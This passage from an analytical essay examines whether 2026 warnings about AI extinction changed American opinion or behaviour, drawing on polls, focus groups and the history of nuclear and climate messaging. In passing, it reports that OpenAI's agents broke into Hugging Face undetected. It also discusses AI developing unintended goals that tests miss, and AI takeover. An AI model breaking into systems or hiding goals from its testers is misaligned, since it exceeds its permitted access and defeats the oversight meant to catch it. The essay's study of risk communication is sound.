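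The two messages can still undermine each other. An official who hears about extinction in private will want to know whether voters care about it, and may find that voters have been writing in about chatbots. Speakers who fear extinction but talk only about jobs in public also risk looking evasive when someone finds out, as Soares argues about SB 1047. They can avoid this by mentioning both concerns, since they can sincerely worry about jobs too.

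Engagious' script mentions both past events and AI's threat to humanity, and is the closest to a compromise that anyone has tested. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not need to mention extinction. But the second round suggests that conservatives and liberals will listen to a warning about AI threatening humanity if they first hear about something that has already happened. The six rules don't include a halt to AI development, so the tests don't show whether people persuaded this way would support the treaty that Soares wants.

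## Polls and public behaviour in 2026

Focus group participants are paid to listen to warnings about AI, but in September 2026 the American public heard them in the news, from people who had worked at leading AI companies and who gave probabilities and dates. Pollsters surveyed people within days. The polls can show whether opinion changed and whether people did anything differently, but not whether the warnings were the cause, because there was no control group that missed the news.

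### The warnings of September 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither company noticed the break-in at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The incident later made an impression on Engagious' focus groups.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay about that week, quotes his reply, in which he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "more than ten per cent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did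 not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. When the BBC asked Coxon for a timeline that Saturday, he gave two years as the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents.

The companies' leaders did not dispute the danger. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. President Trump said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

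Coxon's worst case was two years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Anyone who followed the story probably heard both within a few days, so a national poll couldn't separate the effects of the two timeframes.

### Three figures that look like a trend

Three polls seem to show belief in an AI catastrophe rising steadily. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, 63% told Politico and the research firm Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk. Less than two weeks later, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival. SmarterArticles cites the Politico poll as evidence that the September week "did move the numbers".

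However, the pollsters asked different questions. The table adds The Argument's poll from earlier in the year, a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, summarized in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
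| Yahoo/YouGov | Oct. 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
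| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly tell Yahoo that it was not very likely, Politico that the risk was moderate, and Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. They would be missing from the 53% but count towards the 63% and the 73%, so a country of such people would appear to grow more alarmed even if nobody changed their mind.

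The results also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the headline figure would have been 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

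Differences in question wording are a much simpler explanation for the variation in the table than large swings in opinion. If the rows were directly comparable, the share who thought extinction likely would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, and most of the alarm in late September would have disappeared by October.

The Yahoo poll also gives reason to doubt that people held these opinions firmly. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both likely. At least 14% must have thought both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably destroy humanity. These last two beliefs are compatible, because a machine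 doesn't have to be cleverer than people to be deadly. But some respondents were probably agreeing with each statement as it came up, without a settled view of the future.

### One question, six results

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", so its surveys can show change over time. The figures below come from YouGov (2023) for April 2023, YouGov (2023) for November 2023, MarketingProfs for the 2024 survey, YouGov (2025) for both 2025 surveys, and YouGov (2026) for the last.

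| Survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points in about twenty months and then recovered. In the spring of 2026 it was almost the same as in April 2023, before the *Statement on AI Risk*, *AI 2027* or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. This series doesn't support the claim that these texts left the public more worried about extinction than before. They may still have had an effect, since concern might have gone on falling without them.

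It is tempting to credit *AI 2027* with the six-point rise between March and June 2025, because the scenario came out in April. The rise is itself barely larger than chance would explain. Each of these smaller surveys has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for a difference between two of them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

points. The scenario's readership was also too small, since the million or so people who visited the website in its first few weeks equal only about 0.4% of American adults. Even if every visitor had been an American who became concerned on reading it, they could have raised the national figure by less than half a point. Any larger effect would have had to come through news coverage and conversation.

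The series isn't perfectly consistent either, because the question was the last of three in April 2023 but came thirtieth in 2026, after respondents had considered deepfakes, harmful weapons and lost jobs. This may matter little, since YouGov asked the question again in another survey later in April 2023 and nearly half of Americans were again concerned.

Small changes in a question's wording can produce odd results. In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That question covers AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so the figure should have been at least as high as the 45% for AI. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction that the conjunction fallacy predicts.

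### Did September change opinion?

The best evidence for the weeks around the warnings comes from two other questions that pollsters repeated. Reuters and Ipsos ask whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In August 36% said yes, and in the poll that ended on September 20, 39% did, the highest share since the question began in March. The August poll came after OpenAI's disclosure but before Coxon's resignation, so it is a reasonable baseline for September's news.

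The September sample was 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The three-point rise is within this margin. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more, in one direction or the other, about 12% of the time. Using the pollsters' published margin of 3 points for each poll would make the margin for the difference slightly wider, at about 4.2.

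Opinion may still have shifted. Two samples of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 5.4 points, so a real increase of three points would usually go undetected. Convincing that many people, about one American in 33, would be a remarkable success for any campaign if the change lasted.

Quinnipiac asks people whether AI will do more good or more harm in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. It was 53% in late September, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Views therefore worsened considerably in the year before the warnings, but not measurably afterwards.

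Most people had noticed the news, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Perhaps the warnings mostly reached people who were already worried. Or people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's effect on society or their own lives, which is all these two questions measure.

Support for slowing AI development was high, but we have no earlier poll to show whether it rose in September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

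### Democrats, Republicans and a pause

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, said that both sides of politics shared the same fear. Whether they do depends on which answers to Politico's poll we compare. The Blaze gives the results by respondents' vote in the 2024 presidential election, and the table adds the categories together.

| Answer | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
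| At least a significant risk | 34% | 43% |
| At least a moderate risk | 61% | 72% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Carry on developing AI | 40% | 28% |

People on the left and right are equally likely to be almost certain of doom, but those on the left are more likely to see a serious risk short of that. The two groups differ more over a pause, whose supporters outnumber opponents by 30 points on the left but only 4 on the right. Still, most people on the right see at least a moderate risk, so they may also listen to a campaign.

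Other polls show wider gaps between the parties. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. CBS News, however, found that views did not closely follow party. These pollsters asked about different risks on different scales, so their findings may all be right.

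The division between liberals and conservatives seems to be recent. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be explained by chance, which would account for only about 8 points even if each survey had included just 300 liberals. On a different question, about AI in daily life, the parties were still nearly level in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

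One explanation is that people take their cue from politicians they trust. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, while Trump dismissed the danger and wanted to win the AI race. But the cues were mixed, because Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also called for federal action. Liberals' concern may also have risen for reasons largely unrelated to extinction, such as distrust of technology executives who had grown close to the Trump administration. The two YouGov surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

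### What people did

SmarterArticles argues that if half of Americans really expected AI to destroy humanity, there would be enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. It concludes that belief rose in September but behavior did not change. The claim that belief rose rests on comparing different polls. The evidence on behavior is stronger, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

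In the spring of 2026, 37% of Americans told YouGov that they used AI tools at least weekly, up from 32% in June 2025. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people are abandoning AI. Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people less worried, either. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

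However, people can use a chatbot and still fear extinction. One person who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and leaves the chance of catastrophe practically unchanged, so a worried person could sensibly keep the subscription and vote for a treaty. Using a product is poor evidence of what someone believes about its danger when that danger depends on what governments and companies do.

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes a September poll by Opinium in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Nearly all of them had cut back rather than stopped. Among people aged 18 to 34, who presumably had more use to cut, the share was about a third. This is the only figure from that month that directly connects the warnings with behavior, but it relies on people's own accounts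 of what they did and why. Someone who had simply lost interest in a chatbot might still give the warnings as the reason. Records from the AI companies would show whether British use fell.

#### Where AI ranked

In The Argument's June poll, few voters made AI a top issue, whether or not they expected extinction. Inflation was still the leading personal concern in Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), named by 45% of voters. In the same survey, 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, so voters can support regulating AI without considering it their top concern.

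SmarterArticles also points to Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, which did not include AI among its sixteen categories. Because respondents couldn't choose AI, the results are weak evidence of how much the public worried about it. The survey also took place six months before the warnings.

The essay's other measure is a protest in London on February 28, 2026, where about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organizers called it the largest AI safety protest yet, though 300 is very few people for a city of nine million. But the march also took place before September, and in Britain, so it can't show how Americans responded to Coxon and Hubinger.

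Searches would be a better measure than polls, because people make them without an interviewer watching. Trippenbach and colleagues found little Google search interest in "AI extinction" even at its peak in 2023, but their analysis ended in 2025. Repeating it for September 2026 could show whether people who heard the warnings then searched for policies or for advice on their own jobs, or didn't search at all.

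#### The midterm elections

The November 3 elections were Americans' first national chance to act on any of this. The Straits Times reported before the vote that noise from data centers was angering neighbors and putting pressure on politicians.

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH describes, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States, twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Even more opposed building them in their own communities. A data center's location doesn't change how much it adds to the danger of superintelligence, so the extra opposition probably comes from local concerns such as noise.

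Votes for candidates are a poor measure of concern about AI, because candidates differ on many subjects. In the September Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 37% of voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, and the same share approved of his handling of the economy. Someone unhappy about both could vote against Trump's party without AI having made any difference.

To isolate the effect of a candidate's position on AI, researchers could show voters pairs of invented candidates who differ on several issues, and assign the AI positions at random. This would show how much a promise to pause AI development raises or lowers a candidate's support, but not whether voters would still be thinking about that promise after a real campaign about prices and immigration.

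### Can doom narratives lead to violence?

A few people may respond to doom narratives with violence, which polls would not detect. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. According to Abrams, the suspect had earlier told journalists making a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and he left a manifesto listing AI executives to kill.

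Abrams argues that such beliefs make violence more likely. People who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. If killing one executive could save eight billion people, someone might persuade himself that the murder was justified. Abrams finds the same pattern in the Islamic State, which recruited followers with prophecies of the last days. He also finds it in the Zizians, a small cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and accept violence as a way to stop it. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid apocalyptic language.

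The suspect's reported words make it plausible that fear of extinction was part of his motive, but they don't show that it caused the attack. If he had never heard of AI risk, he might have attacked another target for another reason. He might also have been drawn to the idea because he was already inclined to violence. Journalists and investigators can describe how his beliefs developed, but they can't observe what he would have done without them.

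One attack also says very little about how common such attacks are. Suppose that in a world without doom narratives there would be one attack like this every two years on average, and that the narratives double the rate to one a year. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing exactly one in a given year is

without the narratives: 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.30

with them: 1 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

The two chances are so close that a year with a single attack hardly helps us tell which case is true. To detect even a doubling, researchers would need many years of records or many more attacks.

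Abrams' other examples are all cases in which apocalyptic belief and violence went together. To judge whether the belief leads to violence, we would also need to count the believers who harmed nobody. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of American adults, or about 100 million people, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. Abrams also mentions Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly twenty years bombing people to bring down industrial society, long before the current warnings about AI. His case suggests that hostility to technology can lead to violence without any story about superintelligence.

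None of this shows that the argument is wrong. A message that reaches a hundred million people could do serious harm even if it pushed only one in fifty million towards violence, and neither a poll nor a survey experiment could detect an effect that rare. An experiment could measure approval of violence, which is more common, by randomly assigning people to read about extinction with or without a lawful remedy and then asking whether violence against AI companies was ever justified. If a remedy reduced approval, speakers would have a reason to include one besides its effect on persuasion. But very few people who approve of violence in a survey go on to commit it, so the experiment would provide only weak evidence about cases like the one in San Francisco.

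## Evidence from nuclear and climate warnings

The public has heard serious warnings about human extinction from AI for only a few years, but it has heard warnings about nuclear war and climate change for decades. On one evening in November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched a film about nuclear war. In 2022 and 2023, psychologists tested eleven climate messages and exercises on people in 63 countries. Neither danger is quite like AI, but both cases show how catastrophe stories that reach a large audience affect worry, policy views and behavior.

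### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties, while conservatives feared mass hysteria. In a White House memo written before the broadcast, also titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) thought the film could significantly affect public opinion. Members of an antinuclear doctors' group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers.

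The hotlines for viewers upset by the film received few calls, according to Overpeck. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a random telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast, found that older children were more upset than younger ones, but that the film was not very upsetting overall.

*The Day After* didn't convert many people to the nuclear freeze, either. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random national samples, taken on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. The surveys found no transformation in views of nuclear war or defense. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. The one surprising change helped President Reagan, even though many people had expected the film to undermine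 his nuclear policies. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably from the same research, in which support for the freeze stayed the same.

That support had little room to grow. Some polls in 1982 had already put it at about eight in ten.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about feelings and intentions as well, and found much more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and were less keen to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent one, yet were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. This combination is surprising because research on fear appeals suggests that feeling less able to help discourages people from acting.

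Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, which reached nearly everyone. But the Soviet walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast may also have contributed, and answering the first survey may have made people think more about nuclear war.

Comparing viewers with nonviewers removes some of these problems. In a hypothetical example, the intention to act rises by 10 points among viewers and 6 among nonviewers. Watching the film could explain the 4-point gap, although people who chose to watch may already have differed from those who didn't. The gap would leave out most of the broadcast's effect if publicity caused the 6-point rise common to both groups, but not if the Geneva walkout caused it.

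#### Worry, salience and policy

In the master's thesis *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) collected national polls from the period. Together with the two studies above, these polls suggest that the film's influence depends on how we define it.

| Outcome | Evidence around the broadcast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 59% worried "a lot" in September, 60% in December | Powell |
| Salience | 18% named nuclear war as the top concern in December, against a 1983 average of 9% | Powell |
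| Perceived likelihood of war | No clear change | Powell |
| Policy views | No shift on arms, more support for Reagan | Crossen and colleagues |
| Sense of efficacy | Lower | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to act | Higher, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |

Worry rose more before the film than after it. The share of people who were worried a lot rose from 51% in June to 59% in September. Between those two polls, on September 1, the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between two polls would be a little over 4 points, so the eight-point rise is probably real and the one-point rise after the film could easily be chance.

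The rise in salience is more impressive but harder to interpret. Powell's average covers polls with different wording, which may explain some of the gap. Another warning may also have contributed. Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" and put the human species at risk. Even in December, 52% named an economic problem as the top concern.

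Many Americans were already avoiding the subject of nuclear war in 1981. In a *Newsweek* poll from that year, which Powell cites, 18% said they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. In The Argument's 2026 poll, some voters expected AI to cause extinction but didn't rank it among their top issues. Some of them may have been avoiding the subject rather than indifferent to it, though the poll didn't ask about avoidance.

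#### Concern and despair

Powell also describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who analyzed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They separated nuclear *concern*, which meant worrying often about nuclear war, from nuclear *despair*, which meant thinking that humanity would probably be annihilated. The two were uncorrelated. Students with more concern took more interest in government and were more inclined to take part in politics, while those with more despair took less interest in government and were more likely to feel worthless and alienated.

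Despair, as Diamond and Bachman defined it, is close to a high p(doom). If the same pattern holds for AI, a campaign that raises people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction without making them worry more often could leave them no more politically active, or even less active. But these findings are correlations, and teenagers who already felt alienated may have been drawn to a bleak view of the future.

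#### The film and the president

Popular accounts give *The Day After* much more credit. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called it arguably the most effective public service announcement ever. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, citing Schofield and Pavelchak, lists the film among those that raised an issue's salience and mobilized the public. A footnote adds that the film affected public opinion and policy. Schofield and Pavelchak's survey does support a rise in salience and in intentions, but it doesn't show a change in policy. Crossen and colleagues found neither a shift in views on arms nor a mobilized public.

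The strongest claims about the film's influence concern Reagan. According to Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Reagan took the film seriously, writing in a diary entry quoted in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* that it left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States had to do everything possible to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. He continued to insist on sending American missiles to Europe, and Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. It may have contributed to his later interest in disarmament, but that autumn also included a NATO exercise that Soviet commanders feared was the start of an attack, and historians can't test what Reagan would have done without the film.

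Reagan's reaction matters for AI because he accepted the film's description of the danger and concluded that his existing policy was right. Officials who believe *AI 2027* could likewise conclude that it supports the policy they already favor, whether that is a US treaty with China or a US effort to build superintelligence first.

### Dire climate messages

In 2011, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that frightening climate messages can make some people more skeptical. They argued that a disaster that kills innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve, and that people can protect this belief by doubting the disaster. The psychologists reported that dire messages increased skepticism among people with a strong belief in a just world when no solution was included, but reduced it when one was.

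The studies were very small. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes one in which 45 people unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences about justice prevailing, to strengthen their belief in a just world, and half got sentences about justice failing. With two groups of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.58 standard deviations, twice the average effect of a fear appeal (0.29). If the true effect were 0.29, the experiment would detect it only about one time in six, and the measured effect would then be at least twice the true one.

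Feinberg and Willer later accepted this criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they and two colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Some of the same researchers contributed to a broader test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Its five replications, with 3,216 people, found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade anyone. The team then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans, and six had significant effects. So climate messages can work, but a small study is a poor guide to which ones do, even if it is famous.

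Making a warning sound graver doesn't necessarily help. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, some of the 10,527 participants were told that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others were told that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message improved people's knowledge of what scientists think (*d* = 0.47), but it raised their own belief in climate change only slightly (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10) and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists agree it is a crisis had no extra benefit.

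#### Eleven approaches in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven was a deliberately gloomy text, with pictures, about how much worse the consequences of climate change could be than people think.

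Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. Those who used social media said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, people could earn up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to do the tedious task of searching a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one.

| Outcome | Gloomy message | Best result |
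|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Little or no change on average | +2.3, from making climate change feel close |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief | +2.6, from writing to a child who will read the letter as an adult |
| Willingness to share the tip | +12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer than the control group | Nothing beat the control group |

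The gloomy message did best on sharing but poorly on tree planting, so a campaign that measured only sharing would have chosen it. The audience figures for *AI 2027* and Shumer's essay are closest to the sharing measure.

The messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long each one took, five others increased tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. They also suggest that a vivid account of climate change might make planting a few trees seem futile. If that is right, a message about AI extinction could discourage someone from writing to a politician, which also takes effort and achieves little alone.

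### *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, lasts far longer than a survey message. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that after seeing the film, cinema audiences knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned, and were more willing to reduce their emissions. But her second study suggested that this willingness doesn't necessarily lead to action.

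The economist Grant Jacobsen found that in the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere, rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, relative to areas further away. Because the study used purchases, it avoids demand effects, in which participants respond as they think researchers want them to. But few people bought offsets at all, so the increase represents a small number of buyers, and there was little sign that they bought again a year later.

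These results suggest that a film can lead viewers to act when they have something easy to buy. *The AI Doc* instead offers its audience public discussion, which is harder to count.

### Near and distant climate dangers

In the 63-country experiment, making climate change feel close raised belief in it the most. The exercise described two recent disasters in the participants' own region, asked which parts of their lives climate change affects, and had them write about the consequences for their families as if these were happening today. Belief rose by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, a small gain for so much effort. The result seems to favor near dates, but we can't tell how much timing contributed because the exercise also made the danger feel closer in place and in social terms.

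Other research is also inconclusive. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) notes that some studies link psychological distance to concern and policy support, while others find inconsistent effects.

Another of Vlasceanu and colleagues' exercises more closely resembled a deadline. Participants imagined themselves in 2030, then about eight years away, when it would be clear whether the world could still keep warming below 2°C, and wrote a letter from that future self to their present one. This raised belief even among people who began with little, and raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief. However, writing a letter to a child, who would read it in about 2055, raised policy support the most. The two letters differ in their writer, reader and subject, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about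 the effect of dates, but it gives no reason to think that a nearer date is always better.

People also wrote both of these letters themselves. The AI-written climate letters from 2050, which parents only read, had no detectable effect on policy support. Working out what to write may matter more than the letter's date.

A deadline could also encourage fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will make a difference. The lower sense of efficacy after *The Day After* and the drop in tree planting after the gloomy message are both consistent with this, but neither the film nor the message gave a deadline. To test the idea, researchers would have to give people the same warning with and without a deadline and ask whether they thought success was still possible.

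### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that nuclear war was also an abstract, existential threat, and reply that it wasn't abstract in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Viewers could therefore connect *The Day After* with something they knew, which isn't possible with an AI takeover because nobody can remember one.

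The lack of a precedent should make AI extinction harder to believe, but it doesn't necessarily make people harder to persuade. Most Americans already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. In a 1982 poll that Powell cites, 53% said they wouldn't want to survive one. A film that confirms what people already think is unlikely to change their views much. Fewer people have settled views about AI, so a story about it may teach them more. In the 27-country test, the messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them.

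Sagan's warning is a closer parallel to warnings about AI than the film is. The destruction of two cities was no precedent for human extinction, so the warning of nuclear winter relied on a scientific model, much as the case for AI extinction relies on argument. The suggested response was also small compared with the danger. After describing what would be the worst disaster in human history, *Parade* suggested that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and offered to deliver the letters. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide treaty, while a step open to its readers is talking to friends.

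Climate change causes visible damage, but that hasn't made the danger feel close to everyone. Sinclair and colleagues report that about 40% of Americans notice little or no effect on their communities and don't expect much in the next 30 years.

A more important difference is how many people already believe in the danger. Average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100 in the 63-country experiment, while in The Argument's poll only 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause extinction. The gloomy climate message reduced policy support among people whose belief was below about 65. Suppose that a message lowers support by 3 points among doubters and raises it by 2 among believers. (These numbers are invented.) With 15% doubters, the average effect is

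0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3 = +1.25

but with 60% doubters it is

0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.00

so the same message would help in one case and do harm in the other. The two effects cancel out when 40% of the audience are doubters. There is some reason for caution, since Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's initial belief statistically instead of asking everyone beforehand. Also, Johanna's frightening article about AI increased support for a regulator on average, among Americans who presumably included many doubters. Still, an average effect from climate research could be misleading for a subject on which most people are unconvinced.

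Climate and AI warnings also differ in the expert opinion behind them. Climate communicators can say that 99% of climate scientists agree that warming is happening and that human activity is the main cause. The closest equivalent for AI is researchers' median risk estimate of 5%, which reassured some of AI Impacts' respondents.

In the autumn of 1983 the US Senate defeated a nuclear freeze resolution, even though polls had shown large majorities in favor of a freeze. The same polls found that most people doubted the Soviet Union would honor an agreement, much as some of Engagious' participants doubted that China would hold back. High support for regulating AI may run into the same difficulty.

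#### Can incidents replace a precedent?

Campaigners can now cite real events as well as imagined ones, including the deaths of teenagers after conversations with chatbots and the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in made catastrophe seem more plausible to Engagious' focus groups.

However, these incidents resemble only part of an extinction story. Recall the five-step story in which each step has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, and the whole has a 33% chance. Suppose the break-in convinced a reader that AI would certainly develop goals its makers didn't intend (step two) and that their tests would fail to reveal them (step three). The chance of the whole story would rise to

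0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

or 51%. That is a large increase, and more than a single incident justifies, because one failure doesn't make the next certain. Even then, the break-in would have told the reader nothing about whether an AI could take over factories and laboratories or kill everyone. A chatbot suicide is further removed still, since it shows that AI can harm people but not that humans are losing control of it.

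The 1983 polls suggest that an incident can affect worry about a catastrophe without resembling it. The attack on the Korean airliner didn't involve nuclear weapons, but worry about nuclear war rose much more in the months when it happened than around the broadcast of *The Day After*. Events can also make a story more powerful. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, opened two weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and became linked to the protests that followed. The film also gave an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*.

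An incident can't change public opinion if people don't hear about it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and a duty officer decided not to follow protocol. It was one of the most alarming events of the Cold War, but it had no effect on that autumn's polls because the public didn't know about it. The Hugging Face break-in was public, but most of Engagious' participants learned of it from the script.

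## Predicted dates that were revised or passed

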